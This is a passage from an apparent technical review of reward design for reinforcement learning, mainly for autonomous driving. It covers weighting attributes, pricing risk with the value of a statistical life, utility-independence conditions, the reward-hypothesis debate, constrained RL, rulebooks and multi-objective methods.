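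This requires fewer measurements, but it depends on the causal links staying the same. With better suspension, the same braking would jolt passengers less but receive the same penalty. It can also score a way of driving instead of an outcome, which is how unsafe shaping often starts. *A Review of Reward Functions* warns that penalties for hard braking, used in two of the papers it reviews, can conflict with safety.

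### Weights as exchange rates

The overall scale of a reward is arbitrary, so only the ratios between weights matter. Each ratio is an exchange rate between two attributes. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain in one objective needed to make up for a loss in another, and describes 12 common mistakes in setting these trade-offs.

Published rewards can imply surprising trade-offs. Knox and colleagues studied one by Min and colleagues (2019) in which the car earns 0.5 points for overtaking and loses 10 for a collision, so 20 overtakings offset one crash. In another, by Liang and colleagues (2018), the car loses 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and the same for overlapping the pavement.

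Most of the publications in *A Review of Reward Functions* add their terms without explicit weights. Constants inside the terms still act as weights, so the review is not quite right to object that this gives safety the same weight as progress. Cai and colleagues' reward, for example, is an unweighted sum on paper, but it deducts 0.1 points for each step and at least 500 for a collision. The main problem with a plain sum is that readers, and perhaps the designer, may not notice how much of one goal it trades for another.

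A weight that is too low can make the agent ignore an attribute. In *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018), an agent lost points for each time step and for accelerating forwards or backwards. When the weight on time was zero, the agent could learn to do nothing, because it lost no points if it never accelerated.

Weights based on importance, such as 70 per cent for time and 30 per cent for comfort, have no clear meaning until the designer specifies the range of each attribute. Suppose the designer rescales trip time so that the fastest route scores 1 and the slowest scores 0. If the routes differ by 5 minutes, the weight on time is the value of saving 5 minutes. If a new set of routes differs by 30 minutes, the weight should be six times as large. In two experiments, *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* found that people who rated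 importance directly did not adjust their weights to the range.

### Money as a common unit

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every attribute in money, so that the designer could add them without separate weights. A drive's score would be the change in expected net profit for everyone affected, with outcomes such as delay and injury valued at what people would pay to avoid them. They knew of no driving system trained on such a reward, although designers already measure reward in money for tasks such as stock trading and tax collection.

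Governments already publish some of the prices. For the risk of death, they use the value of a statistical life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $116 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life is then $11.6 million, which was the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020.

Suppose the car can take a faster route that saves its passenger 4 minutes, burns $0.20 more fuel and adds a 1-in-100-million risk of death. At $18 an hour, the time is worth $1.20. At $11.6 million per death, the risk costs $0.116. The faster route is better by about $0.88, unless the passenger would pay more than that to avoid a rougher ride.

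The department's 2026 slides use higher values of $21.80 for an hour of a person's travel time and $13.7 million for a statistical life, both in 2024 dollars.

| Effect of the faster route | At $18 an hour and $11.6 million | At $21.80 an hour and $13.7 million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes saved | +$1.200 | +$1.453 |
| Extra fuel | −$0.200 | −$0.200 |
| Added risk of death | −$0.116 | −$0.137 |
| Total before comfort | +$0.884 | +$1.116 |

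The advantage grows to about $1.12. The US Department of Transportation keeps updating its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which gives an even newer figure of $14.2 million for 2025. Using that figure would raise the cost of the risk by only half a cent.

The exact value of a statistical life hardly affects the choice of route in this example, but the estimate of the risk affects it much more. At the 2024 value of time, the slower route would be the better choice only if a statistical life were worth more than $125 million. If the added risk were 1 in 10 million, however, it would cost $1.37, and the slower route would be better by about $0.12. An engineer would need hundreds of millions of trips to distinguish that risk from the original estimate by counting deaths.

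Comfort could also decide which route is better. For public transport, the 2024 guidance valued an hour of standing at $19.40 more than an ordinary hour of travel. It also estimated that rail's advantages over bus are worth about a 20 per cent cut in time on board, plus a fixed bonus per trip. Suppose the faster route takes 20 minutes, and its rougher ride makes that time 20 per cent more costly to the passenger. That adds the equivalent of 4 minutes, which cancels the whole time saving, so the slower route is better by $0.34. The 20 per cent is only a rough guide, because it also covers station quality, reliability and other differences between bus and rail.

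### Objections to pricing life

Many people find it offensive to put a price on life, and the name of the measure adds to the offense. The figure adds up what people pay for small reductions in risk, and the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that safety already influences the jobs people choose and the products they buy. The figure doesn't mean that anyone would accept death for $13.7 million. Most people would presumably refuse even a 1-in-10 chance of death for $1.37 million, although the arithmetic is the same. The price therefore applies only when the risk is small, and the risk from a car that is still learning to drive is not.

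A second objection is that the price depends on what people can afford. The US Department of Transportation's first figure was $2.5 million in 1993, according to its *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). The figure has since risen to $14.2 million, and its annual updates reflect growth in real incomes as well as prices. By the same logic, a poor person's life would be worth less than a rich person's. Officials avoid that result within a country by choosing to use a single national figure.

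People also disagree about whether all lives should have the same monetary value. In April 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, a summary of the decision, gives legal problems and fairness as the reasons. If a taxi company had adopted the earlier rule, its cars would have taken longer detours to avoid streets near schools.

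The best reply to these objections is that any weighted sum containing both time and safety already equates harm with some amount of delay. Cai and colleagues' reward deducts 1 point per second of travel. It deducts about 193,000 points for hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h, the same as for 54 hours of delay. At $21.80 an hour, that delay is worth about $1,170. At the walking pace of their simulated car, the penalty for a collision is worth only about $14. Converting the penalties into dollars makes it easier to see that they are too low, which Cai and colleagues surely didn't intend.

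This reply will not persuade someone who thinks no amount of saved time can justify certain risks. That person rejects the weighted sum and would want safety to be a constraint or a higher priority.

### Small penalties and rare disasters

Realistic prices create a problem of scale. If the car makes ten decisions a second, the passenger's time costs about $0.0006 per decision. A death costs $13.7 million, about 23 billion times as much.

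Small penalties can still add up to more than a large one. Chen and colleagues (2019), whose reward is also in the driving survey, deducted 0.1 points every tenth of a second to encourage the car to arrive quickly, and 10 points for a collision. Ten seconds of waiting therefore loses as many points as a collision. *A Review of Reward Functions* explains that, with rewards like this, a car blocked by an obstacle may score better by driving into it than by waiting. To catch this mistake, the designer can multiply each small penalty by the longest time it might reasonably apply.

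A rare, enormous penalty is also hard to learn from. Suppose a policy has a 1-in-100-million risk of death per trip, so that the true average cost is $0.137. An engineer who simulates a million trips has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no deaths and so estimating the cost at zero. If one death occurs, the estimate jumps to $13.70 per trip, 100 times too high.

Rounding in the software can erase the smaller amounts. Neural network programs often store numbers in a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. Near 13.7 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 1 apart, so adding $0.36 for a minute of delay to a loss of that size changes nothing.

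Engineers often respond by clipping or rescaling rewards. If rewards are in dollars and the program clips each one at −1, a death counts the same as 2 minutes and 45 seconds of delay. Dividing every reward by the same constant keeps the exchange rates between attributes, though it may make the smallest rewards too small to affect learning. Rescaling each attribute separately changes the exchange rates unless the designer adjusts the weights to compensate. This can easily happen by accident if the program scales each term by how much it has varied so far, because the crash term may not have varied at all.

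The reward could also include a penalty for risk, instead of a penalty only when someone dies. A model would estimate the danger at each step, perhaps from the time left before a collision at current speeds, and its expected cost would be deducted from the reward. On the faster route, these deductions would add up to $0.137 on every trip. The learner would get a steady signal, but the reward would be only as good as the risk model. *A Review of Reward Functions* recommends combining a continuous term for risk with a penalty for actual collisions. However, if both terms include the full cost of a death, the reward counts every expected death twice.

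### Disagreement between people and places

A total can hide who gains and who loses. On the faster route, the passenger saves time worth $1.45. The taxi company pays $0.20 more for fuel, although it may recover this by fitting in more trips. If the route is more dangerous because it passes through a crowded street, pedestrians bear the risk, valued at $0.137, without compensation. A regulator who adds up these amounts would prefer the faster route, as would the passenger, but the pedestrians would not.

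Knox and colleagues list many other people with a stake in how a car drives, including manufacturers, local residents and society as a whole. They found no research on measuring how well a reward matches all their interests. The weight each group deserves may also vary between vehicles, and even between regions for the same car.

Prices based on income can make the conflict worse. The US Department of Transportation values travel time as a percentage of hourly income, with different values for different kinds of trip. Suppose a taxi company applied this idea to each passenger and valued a rich passenger's time at $50 an hour. The 4 minutes would be worth $3.33, so the faster route would be worthwhile at 2.5 times the risk an average passenger's time could justify. Pedestrians would be in more danger because the person in the car earned more. Using the same value of time for every passenger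 prevents this.

Official values also differ from place to place. California's transport department values an hour of personal travel at $16.45 in 2021 dollars (Caltrans, 2026), or about $18.90 after inflation to 2024. At that rate, saving 4 minutes is worth $1.26, which is $0.19 less than under the federal value. The difference is larger than the whole cost of the added risk.

California's model uses a price of $48 a ton for carbon dioxide, while the federal value is now zero. The difference matters little for the faster route, because the extra $0.20 of petrol produces about 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide, which costs about 2 cents at California's price. The price of local pollution varies more. Within California, the price of nitrogen oxides ranges from $15,100 to $69,200 a ton, depending on the region.

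Knox and colleagues describe two ways to handle these differences. A designer can write a separate reward for each setting, or use a single reward that depends on where the car is and whom it serves, with that information given to the car as input. The second option lets a single policy apply what it learns in one region to another. Either way, someone has to decide how much weight to give each group.

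### When adding is legitimate

Even with perfect weights, a weighted sum is correct only if the value of one attribute doesn't depend on the others. Decision theorists worked out the conditions in the 1960s and 1970s, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory in a standard 1976 book. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) gives a short account of it.

Two kinds of independence are involved:

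- Two attributes are preferentially independent of the rest if the trade-off between them stays the same whatever the levels of the other attributes. For example, the amount of fuel a passenger would burn to save a minute should not depend on how smooth the ride is.
- An attribute is utility independent of the rest if people's choices between gambles on it stay the same whatever the levels of the other attributes. For example, a passenger who prefers a certain 20-minute trip to an even chance of 10 or 30 minutes should do so in both a smooth car and a rough one.

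Suppose there are at least three attributes. If one of them is utility independent of all the others, and each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest, then the utility function has one of two forms. It is either additive,

u = Σ kᵢuᵢ(xᵢ),

or multiplicative,

1 + ku = Π (1 + kkᵢuᵢ(xᵢ)).

u and each uᵢ run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The constant kᵢ is the utility of an outcome that is best on attribute i and worst on every other attribute. The additive form is correct only if these constants add up to 1.

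The two-attribute case shows why. If each attribute is utility independent of the other, the utility is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

Suppose a fast but rough trip and a slow but smooth one each score 0.3, while a fast and smooth trip scores 1. The last term is then 0.4u₁u₂, a bonus for trips that are both fast and smooth. A weighted sum has no such term, so it cannot represent this passenger's preferences.

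Knox and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a trip succeeds only if the car arrives without colliding. Let a be 1 if the car arrives and s be 1 if it avoids a collision, with both 0 otherwise. Success is the product a × s, which no weighted sum w₁a + w₂s can match. The sum must be 0 when the car arrives after a collision, so w₁ must be 0. It must also be 0 when the car stays safely parked, so w₂ must be 0. A successful trip would then score 0 instead of 1.

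A designer can test for this kind of failure with two gambles:

- an even chance that the car arrives safely or that it collides and never arrives;
- an even chance that the car arrives after a collision or that it stays safely parked.

In both gambles, the chance of arriving is one half and so is the chance of a collision. Any weighted sum of a and s therefore scores the two gambles equally. Someone who wants trips that are both complete and safe will prefer the first gamble, because it offers a 50 per cent chance of such a trip and the second offers none.

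The usual fix is to add an attribute for the combination, such as 1 point for arriving without a collision. The reward is still a sum, but one of its terms now includes the interaction. Shi and Knox use this argument to defend linear rewards. Linear rewards are also easier to interpret, and Shi and Knox's method for fitting weights requires them.

The same approach handles an attribute whose units differ in value, because each uᵢ in Keeney's formula can be a curve, whereas Σ wᵢxᵢ values every unit of an attribute equally. The US Department of Transportation's 2024 guidance notes that the first few feet of a pavement's width are likely to be worth more than later ones, and recommends its average values only for widening pavements of up to 30 feet.

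According to *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015), an additive function can represent a ranking if the trade-offs among any set of attributes do not depend on the rest. Reinforcement learning needs a stronger condition because it also averages over uncertain outcomes. Suppose a passenger's utility is a speed rating multiplied by a comfort rating. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and keeps the ranking of trips. But the passenger prefers an even chance of a utility of 1 or 9, which averages 5, to a certain utility of 4. In logarithms, the gamble averages 1.10 and the certain trip scores 1.39, so an agent trained on the sum would choose the certain trip.

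Analysts have measured utility functions that are not sums of separate terms for each factor. Keeney describes a study by Yntema and Klem in which 20 US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landing with different cloud heights, visibility and remaining fuel. Yntema and Klem used a formula in which the effect of each factor could depend on the other two, which required eight scaling constants. They gave each pilot 40 pairs of situations, compared the pilot's choices with the formula's predictions, and found the results satisfactory.

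Such formulas need more judgements as the number of attributes grows, so Keeney considers the additive and multiplicative forms the practical ones for four or more. These two forms may be good approximations even if the independence conditions do not hold exactly. Their accuracy for a car depends partly on how well it drives. A weighted sum gives credit for a smooth ride even on a trip that ends in a fatal crash. This error is negligible if such a crash happens once in 100 million trips, but it affects half the trips of a beginner that crashes half the time.

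## When one number is not enough: constraints, priorities and separate scores

Curved utilities and interaction terms make a weighted sum more flexible, but the result is still one number. Under Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, one number is always enough, because "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If the hypothesis is true, a designer who cannot express a goal as a reward hasn't found the right reward yet. Otherwise, some goals need another kind of instruction.

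### The argument over a single reward

The best-known case for a single reward is *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021). Its main proposal, which differs from the reward hypothesis, is that an agent maximising reward in a rich enough environment will develop the abilities we associate with intelligence, such as perception, language and social skill.

Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 at every earlier step. Earlier researchers had given Go programs separate objectives for openings, tactics and endgames, and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned to balance attack against defence because each mattered only as far as it helped to win. By analogy, a self-driving car with one overall score could learn when to give up comfort for safety.

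Silver and colleagues also argue that a single reward can represent, among other things, weighted combinations of objectives, attitudes to risk and people's ratings of the result. They regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, and think a solution to the general problem would solve those cases too.

Silver and colleagues also describe an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. It might learn to navigate, understand tides, persuade people to help and build a company. They use this example to argue that intelligence can arise from almost any reward. But the agent would use all of these abilities to collect pebbles, so the argument does not help a designer find a reward that matches what people want.

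Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that agents should receive a list of rewards (a vector), one for each objective, instead of a single number (a scalar). They argue that the list is more general, because a single reward is a list with one entry. An agent that receives separate rewards can also learn about all of them at once and adapt quickly if their importance changes, whereas an agent that receives only the total has to learn again.

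Vamplew and colleagues also point out that animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain, even though evolution selects only for reproductive success. They argue that one signal could not combine these drives, since pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. This is their weakest argument, because a single reward could depend on how hungry the animal is and penalise hunger heavily only when it becomes severe.

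Their point about generality is correct but incomplete, because a list of scores does not determine which policy is best. The designer must also supply a rule for comparing lists. The dispute is then about whether a single reward can express every reasonable rule.

### The conditions for a reward to exist

Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If the goal is to follow one particular policy, the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows this with a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action and −1 otherwise. This reward is little use to a designer, who would already have to know the right action in every situation.

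Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, instead treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles, where the outcome of each gamble is a history of everything that happened. They prove that a suitable reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five conditions:

- **Completeness.** For any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
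- **Independence.** If A is better than B, it stays better when each is mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ that depends only on that step.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and continuity is what makes the indifference test for collision penalties possible. Together they guarantee that each history has a utility. The designer could then reward each step by the change in utility it causes, but this reward might depend on everything that had happened so far. Standard algorithms need a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. The fifth condition guarantees one, because it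 gives

u(step, then history h) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(h).

The preferences of a passenger with a flight to catch can violate the fifth condition. Suppose the passenger must arrive within 40 minutes and cares about nothing else. Without traffic, a 35-minute trip succeeds and a 50-minute trip fails. A ten-minute jam at the start makes both fail, so the difference in value disappears and γ for the jam must be 0. But with the same jam, a 20-minute trip still succeeds and a 50-minute trip still fails, so the difference in value between them is unchanged and γ must also be 1. No Markov reward fits both comparisons unless the car's state includes the time since departure. If it does, a reward of +1 for arriving within 40 minutes is enough.

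The other conditions are also open to dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals that cannot be compared. Under the completeness condition, a designer can be indifferent between justice and mercy, for instance, but cannot regard them as incomparable. Bowling and colleagues therefore identify the goals for which the hypothesis holds, rather than confirming or refuting it.

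### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. If the state contains only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes these four policies better than all others.

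A second task has two states with the same two actions in each, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Suppose its choices do not affect which state comes next. Let x₁ and x₂ be the contributions of actions 1 and 2 to the return in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ their contributions in the second. The two acceptable policies return x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the two unacceptable ones return x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the unacceptable policies cannot both return less than the acceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the unacceptable ones must be optimal too.

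As with the flight, adding memory to the state solves the problem. If the state records the agent's earlier choice, the reward can depend on whether the next choice differs.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient linear programming method that checks whether a suitable reward exists in a small, fully known environment and returns one if it does. They tried it on random sets of acceptable policies, typically in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks may be quite unlike the ones people want, so these results don't show how often a real designer would have this problem.

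Even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. This matters for a car that trains in one town and drives in another.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study three kinds of goal that designers are more likely to have: pursuing several objectives, being cautious about risk, and controlling what the agent could do.

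For several objectives, they prove that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of the separate expected returns. This rules out, apart from degenerate cases:

- ranking policies on the most important objective and using the others only to break ties;
- judging each policy by its worst score;
- counting how many targets a policy meets;
- maximising one objective once another has reached a required level.

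The reason is that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, where the weights are how often the policy takes that action in that state. A rule with a sharp threshold or a strict order does not have this form. The same reason applies to a broader class of goals, including constrained ones. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that no reward that stays fixed over time can express these goals.

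Skalse and Abate illustrate risk aversion with a choice between a certain return of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble averages 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected return takes it. A cautious designer might prefer to maximise the average square root of the return, which is 2.24 for the certain option and 1.66 for the gamble. But if the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, any two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order have returns that differ only by a change of scale and an added constant. Taking the square root preserves the ranking but changes the returns in a different way, so no Markov reward can have a return equal to the square root of the original one.

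*Reward is enough* claims that rewards can represent aversion to risk. That claim and this one are both right, despite the apparent contradiction, because they rest on different assumptions. If the state includes the total reward so far and γ is 1, the designer can replace each reward with the increase it causes in the square root of that total. The new rewards then add up to the square root of the original return. If the state doesn't include the total, the reward at each step can't depend on how much the agent has already received.

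The third kind of goal concerns what remains possible, for example "you should always be able to return to the start". A car might need to keep enough charge to reach a charging station, whether or not it goes there. In one known town, the designer could work out every position and battery level from which the car can reach a charger, and penalise the others. That reward would be wrong as soon as a charger closed. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any goal of this kind, each environment has a reward that works, but no single reward works in all environments unless the goal never really depended on what was possible.

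The standard in these theorems is demanding because the reward must rank every policy correctly, including bad ones. If only the best policy matters, and it is deterministic and needs no memory, some reward always makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter standard by arguing that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

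### Three policies and no suitable weights

To see what a weighted sum can miss, suppose a designer scores three driving policies on speed and safety, where higher is better for both.

| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 |
| Timid | 0 | 10 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 |

Let the weight on speed be w and the weight on safety 1 − w. The reckless policy has a weighted total of 10w, the timid one 10(1 − w), and the moderate one 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the reckless or the timid policy always totals at least 5. No weights select the moderate policy, although a designer who wants at least 3 on both speed and safety would choose it.

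Suppose one policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a moderate policy scores 4 on both. A weighted sum that gives speed weight w and safety weight 1 − w never selects the moderate policy. On a graph of speed against safety, weighted sums can select only policies on the outer boundary, and the point (4, 4) lies below the line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). If the moderate policy scored 6 on both, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

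A car that alternates between reckless and timid trips averages 5 on both scores. That beats the moderate policy and meets the designer's requirement, as long as only averages matter. If each trip has to score at least 3 on both, every trip fails.

Whether to judge an attribute on each trip or by its average over many trips depends on the attribute. A taxi company can reasonably average fuel use over a year, but a passenger on a reckless trip gains nothing from someone else's timid trip the day before. A weighted sum of the attributes cannot express this difference, because averaging each trip's weighted sum gives the same result as averaging each attribute first and then taking the weighted sum.

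If the designer's requirement applies to each trip separately, one number can still be enough. The car could earn +1 at the end of each trip that scores at least 3 on both measures, provided its state includes both running totals. This reward selects the moderate policy, but it is sparse and would be hard to learn from. If the requirement applies to averages over many trips, no reward for a single trip can express it, because whether one trip is acceptable depends on the others.

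### Setting a limit and letting the algorithm find the weight

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses one objective to maximise and sets limits on the others:

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected cost, such as hard braking per trip, and d is the limit. The usual method combines them with a multiplier λ:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d).

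Training repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy on the combined reward r − λc, where c is the cost at each step.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(J_C − d), or with zero if that is negative. The step size η sets how fast λ changes.

The penalty rises if the car exceeds the limit and falls if it stays below. A lower penalty gives the car's main objective more weight.

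Suppose a fast policy earns 10 points and brakes hard 4 times per trip, while a slow policy earns 6 points and never brakes hard. The designer allows an average of one hard brake per trip. When λ is zero, the car drives fast. With η = 0.1, each update then adds 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.3 to λ. Once λ passes 1, the fast policy scores less than the slow one, so the car slows down and λ falls by 0.1 per update. After that, λ hovers around 1 and the car drives fast about a quarter of the time, averaging one hard brake and 7 points per trip.

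Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why the designer cannot fix λ at 1 and use an ordinary reward. At λ = 1 both policies score exactly 6, so every mixture of them also scores 6, and the reward does not favour the right mixture over always driving fast. A fixed weight would work if there were also a moderate policy with 8 points and one hard brake, because that policy would score highest for any λ between 0.67 and 2.

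This method still does not find the moderate policy in the speed and safety example, because at every value of λ the algorithm maximises a weighted sum. If the designer maximises speed and requires an average safety score of at least 3, the best solution is to drive recklessly on 70 per cent of trips and timidly on the rest, which averages 7 for speed and 3 for safety.

The braking example also violates independence. Given a choice between always fast and always slow, the designer must choose slow, since only that policy is within the limit. Suppose instead that each option is mixed with the slow policy, which is followed three times in four. The first mixture averages one hard brake and 7 points, and the second averages none and 6 points. Both are within the limit, so the designer prefers the mixture that contains the fast policy. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that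 constrained goals fall outside their theorem. This can be seen as a fault in the reward hypothesis or in the goal. The limit treats an average of 1.01 hard brakes as unacceptable and 0.99 as fine, which few people would defend as a description of comfort.

Still, limits are often easier to choose than weights. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) recommends using constraints instead of fixed penalties, and *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) defines robot tasks entirely by constraints and adjusts the weights automatically.

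*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds constraints to GRPO, an algorithm widely used to train language models, where designers also have to combine several rewards. GRPO makes a group of attempts from the same starting point, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

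The order in which the program combines and divides the scores matters. Suppose half of all attempts succeed and 1 per cent break a rule, with 1 point for each success or violation. The standard deviation is 0.5 for successes and about 0.1 for violations. If the program combines the two with equal weights before dividing, violations have only about a fifth as much influence as successes. Changing one multiplier also changes the standard deviation of the total, which rescales every other term. Girgis and colleagues instead divide each part by its own standard deviation before combining them.

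This would be a mistake if the weights had been carefully chosen, because it changes how much each attribute counts relative to the others. It does less harm here because nobody chose the multipliers by hand, and they can adjust until the limits hold. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not exactly the original constrained objective.

They tested the method on a 10 by 10 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery fall below 10 per cent. A fifth of the tiles were lava, and the agent could recharge by standing still. They set a limit of 1 per cent on the rate of each violation. Over 512,000 training episodes, learning was more stable when the program scaled each part separately. The method also kept closer to its limits on a driving benchmark and in a mathematical reasoning task, while performing the tasks as well or better.

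Choosing the limits can still take a lot of work. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied limits to simulated bodies learning to walk. These were easier to interpret than weights because they had physical units, such as newton metres of torque at a joint. But finding the values that made the movement most like a human's took an extensive search, and a body with active trunk muscles needed quite different limits from one without.

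Rare disasters are still hard to learn from when the designer sets a limit instead of a penalty. A designer could limit crashes to one per 112,000 km, the rate for American drivers aged 16–17, without calculating a penalty. But if the algorithm updates the penalty weight λ every 1,000 km, a car exactly at the limit will have had no crash since the previous update about 99 per cent of the time. λ will drift down at almost every update and then jump after a crash.

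The limit also applies to an average across episodes. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) tests a constrained agent with budgets of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 violations per episode. An agent can meet a budget of 1 by breaking one rule in every episode or ten rules in every tenth episode. If the second pattern is worse, the designer also has to limit the share of bad episodes.

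Finally, the best policy within a limit may have to choose at random, like the car that drives fast on a quarter of its trips. Szepesvári notes that this is hard to defend in autonomous driving, where people expect someone to explain and answer for each decision. The designer could require a policy that never randomises, but even determining whether any such policy meets the limits is computationally intractable in the worst case.

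### Putting the rules in order

A designer who won't give up any safety, however much time it would save, can rank the objectives instead. Under a strict, or lexicographic, order, the car compares two options on safety first, and on time only if they are equally safe.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a Q-learning method that handles objectives in order of priority, without weights. The agent keeps separate estimates for norm violations and for reward, with another tier in between. In each state, it finds the actions with the fewest expected violations, uses the middle tier to choose among those, and then picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

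Rulebooks, a method from autonomous driving, allow more flexible orderings of rules. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), one rule can have priority over another, as avoiding collisions does over using turn signals correctly. Two rules can also have equal rank, or they can be incomparable, like the rules on damage to property and harm to animals.

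Each rule has a score for how badly a drive violates it. Drive x is at least as good as drive y if, for every rule that x violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. For example, a car that crosses a solid line to avoid a cyclist does better than one that stays in its lane and hits the cyclist, because the rule about collisions has higher priority than the rule about lanes.

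*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes weighted sums as the case where all rules have equal rank, but this is true only if the designer first adds those rules together. Under the definition above, if two rules have equal rank and each of two drives does better on a different rule, neither drive is at least as good as the other. The designer then needs weights or another tie-breaker before the car can choose.

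The order of the rules can also be wrong. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, starts with a rulebook and a set of driving examples that people have labelled with their preferences. A program tries swapping the priorities of two groups of rules at a time, keeps the swap that most increases agreement with the labels, and repeats this until no swap helps. The resulting rulebooks agreed with people significantly more often than the original did. Even after putting the rules in order, the designers still had to check their judgement against other people's.

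Strict priority fails when actions never tie on the top priority. A parked car has a lower risk of collision than any moving car, so a car that puts collision risk first will never set off. If it has to drive, it will take an hour's detour to reduce the risk of a crash by one in a trillion. Estimates from a neural network make this worse, because two actions will almost never have exactly the same estimated risk, so the lower priorities may never affect the choice.

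Ranking safety strictly above time violates continuity, in Bowling and colleagues' terms. No saving in time makes up for even a tiny risk of a collision, so there is no collision probability at which the two break even. A very large weight on safety can imitate strict priority when risks differ by at least some minimum amount. If the differences can be arbitrarily small, some will be too small to outweigh a saving in time, even with that weight.

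The designer could treat small differences in risk as ties, but this can make the preferences circular. Suppose three routes have risks of 1, 2 and 3 in a billion, the riskier routes are faster, and differences of 1.5 in a billion or less count as ties. The third route ranks above the second, and the second above the first, because they are faster. But the first ranks above the third, because their risks differ by 2 in a billion. The designer can avoid this by turning the top priority into a fixed limit, so that any risk below 3 in a billion is acceptable and only the excess above it counts as a violation.

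### Leaving the weights until after training

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the scores separate during training. Some methods train a collection of policies, each for a different set of weights. Others train one policy that takes the weights as an extra input. For each practice run, the program picks a set of weights, gives them to the policy and uses them to calculate its reward. After training, a person can change the policy's behaviour by changing the weights, without further training.

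*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) applied this to lorries in simulated motorway traffic. It produced policies that made different trade-offs between completing the trip safely, the cost of the driver's time and the cost of energy. The trade-offs persisted at different traffic densities and were close to those from a mathematical analysis. An operator could therefore see how much a faster delivery would add to the energy cost before choosing a policy. The experiments did not include towns or complex intersections.

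The same approach has worked on physical machines. *AMOR* (2025) trained simulated characters and robots to follow recorded movements, and its designers adjusted the reward weights after training to reduce the difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and reality. With an ordinary reward, each adjustment would have required retraining.

If the final choice is still a set of weights, however, no set will produce the moderate policy with scores of 4 and 4. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports agents trained with ethical weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and notes that such a sweep can find only policies on the outer boundary. The number of weight combinations also grows quickly with the number of objectives. In steps of 10 per cent, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. A policy that has to cover them all may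 get little training on the one the user picks.

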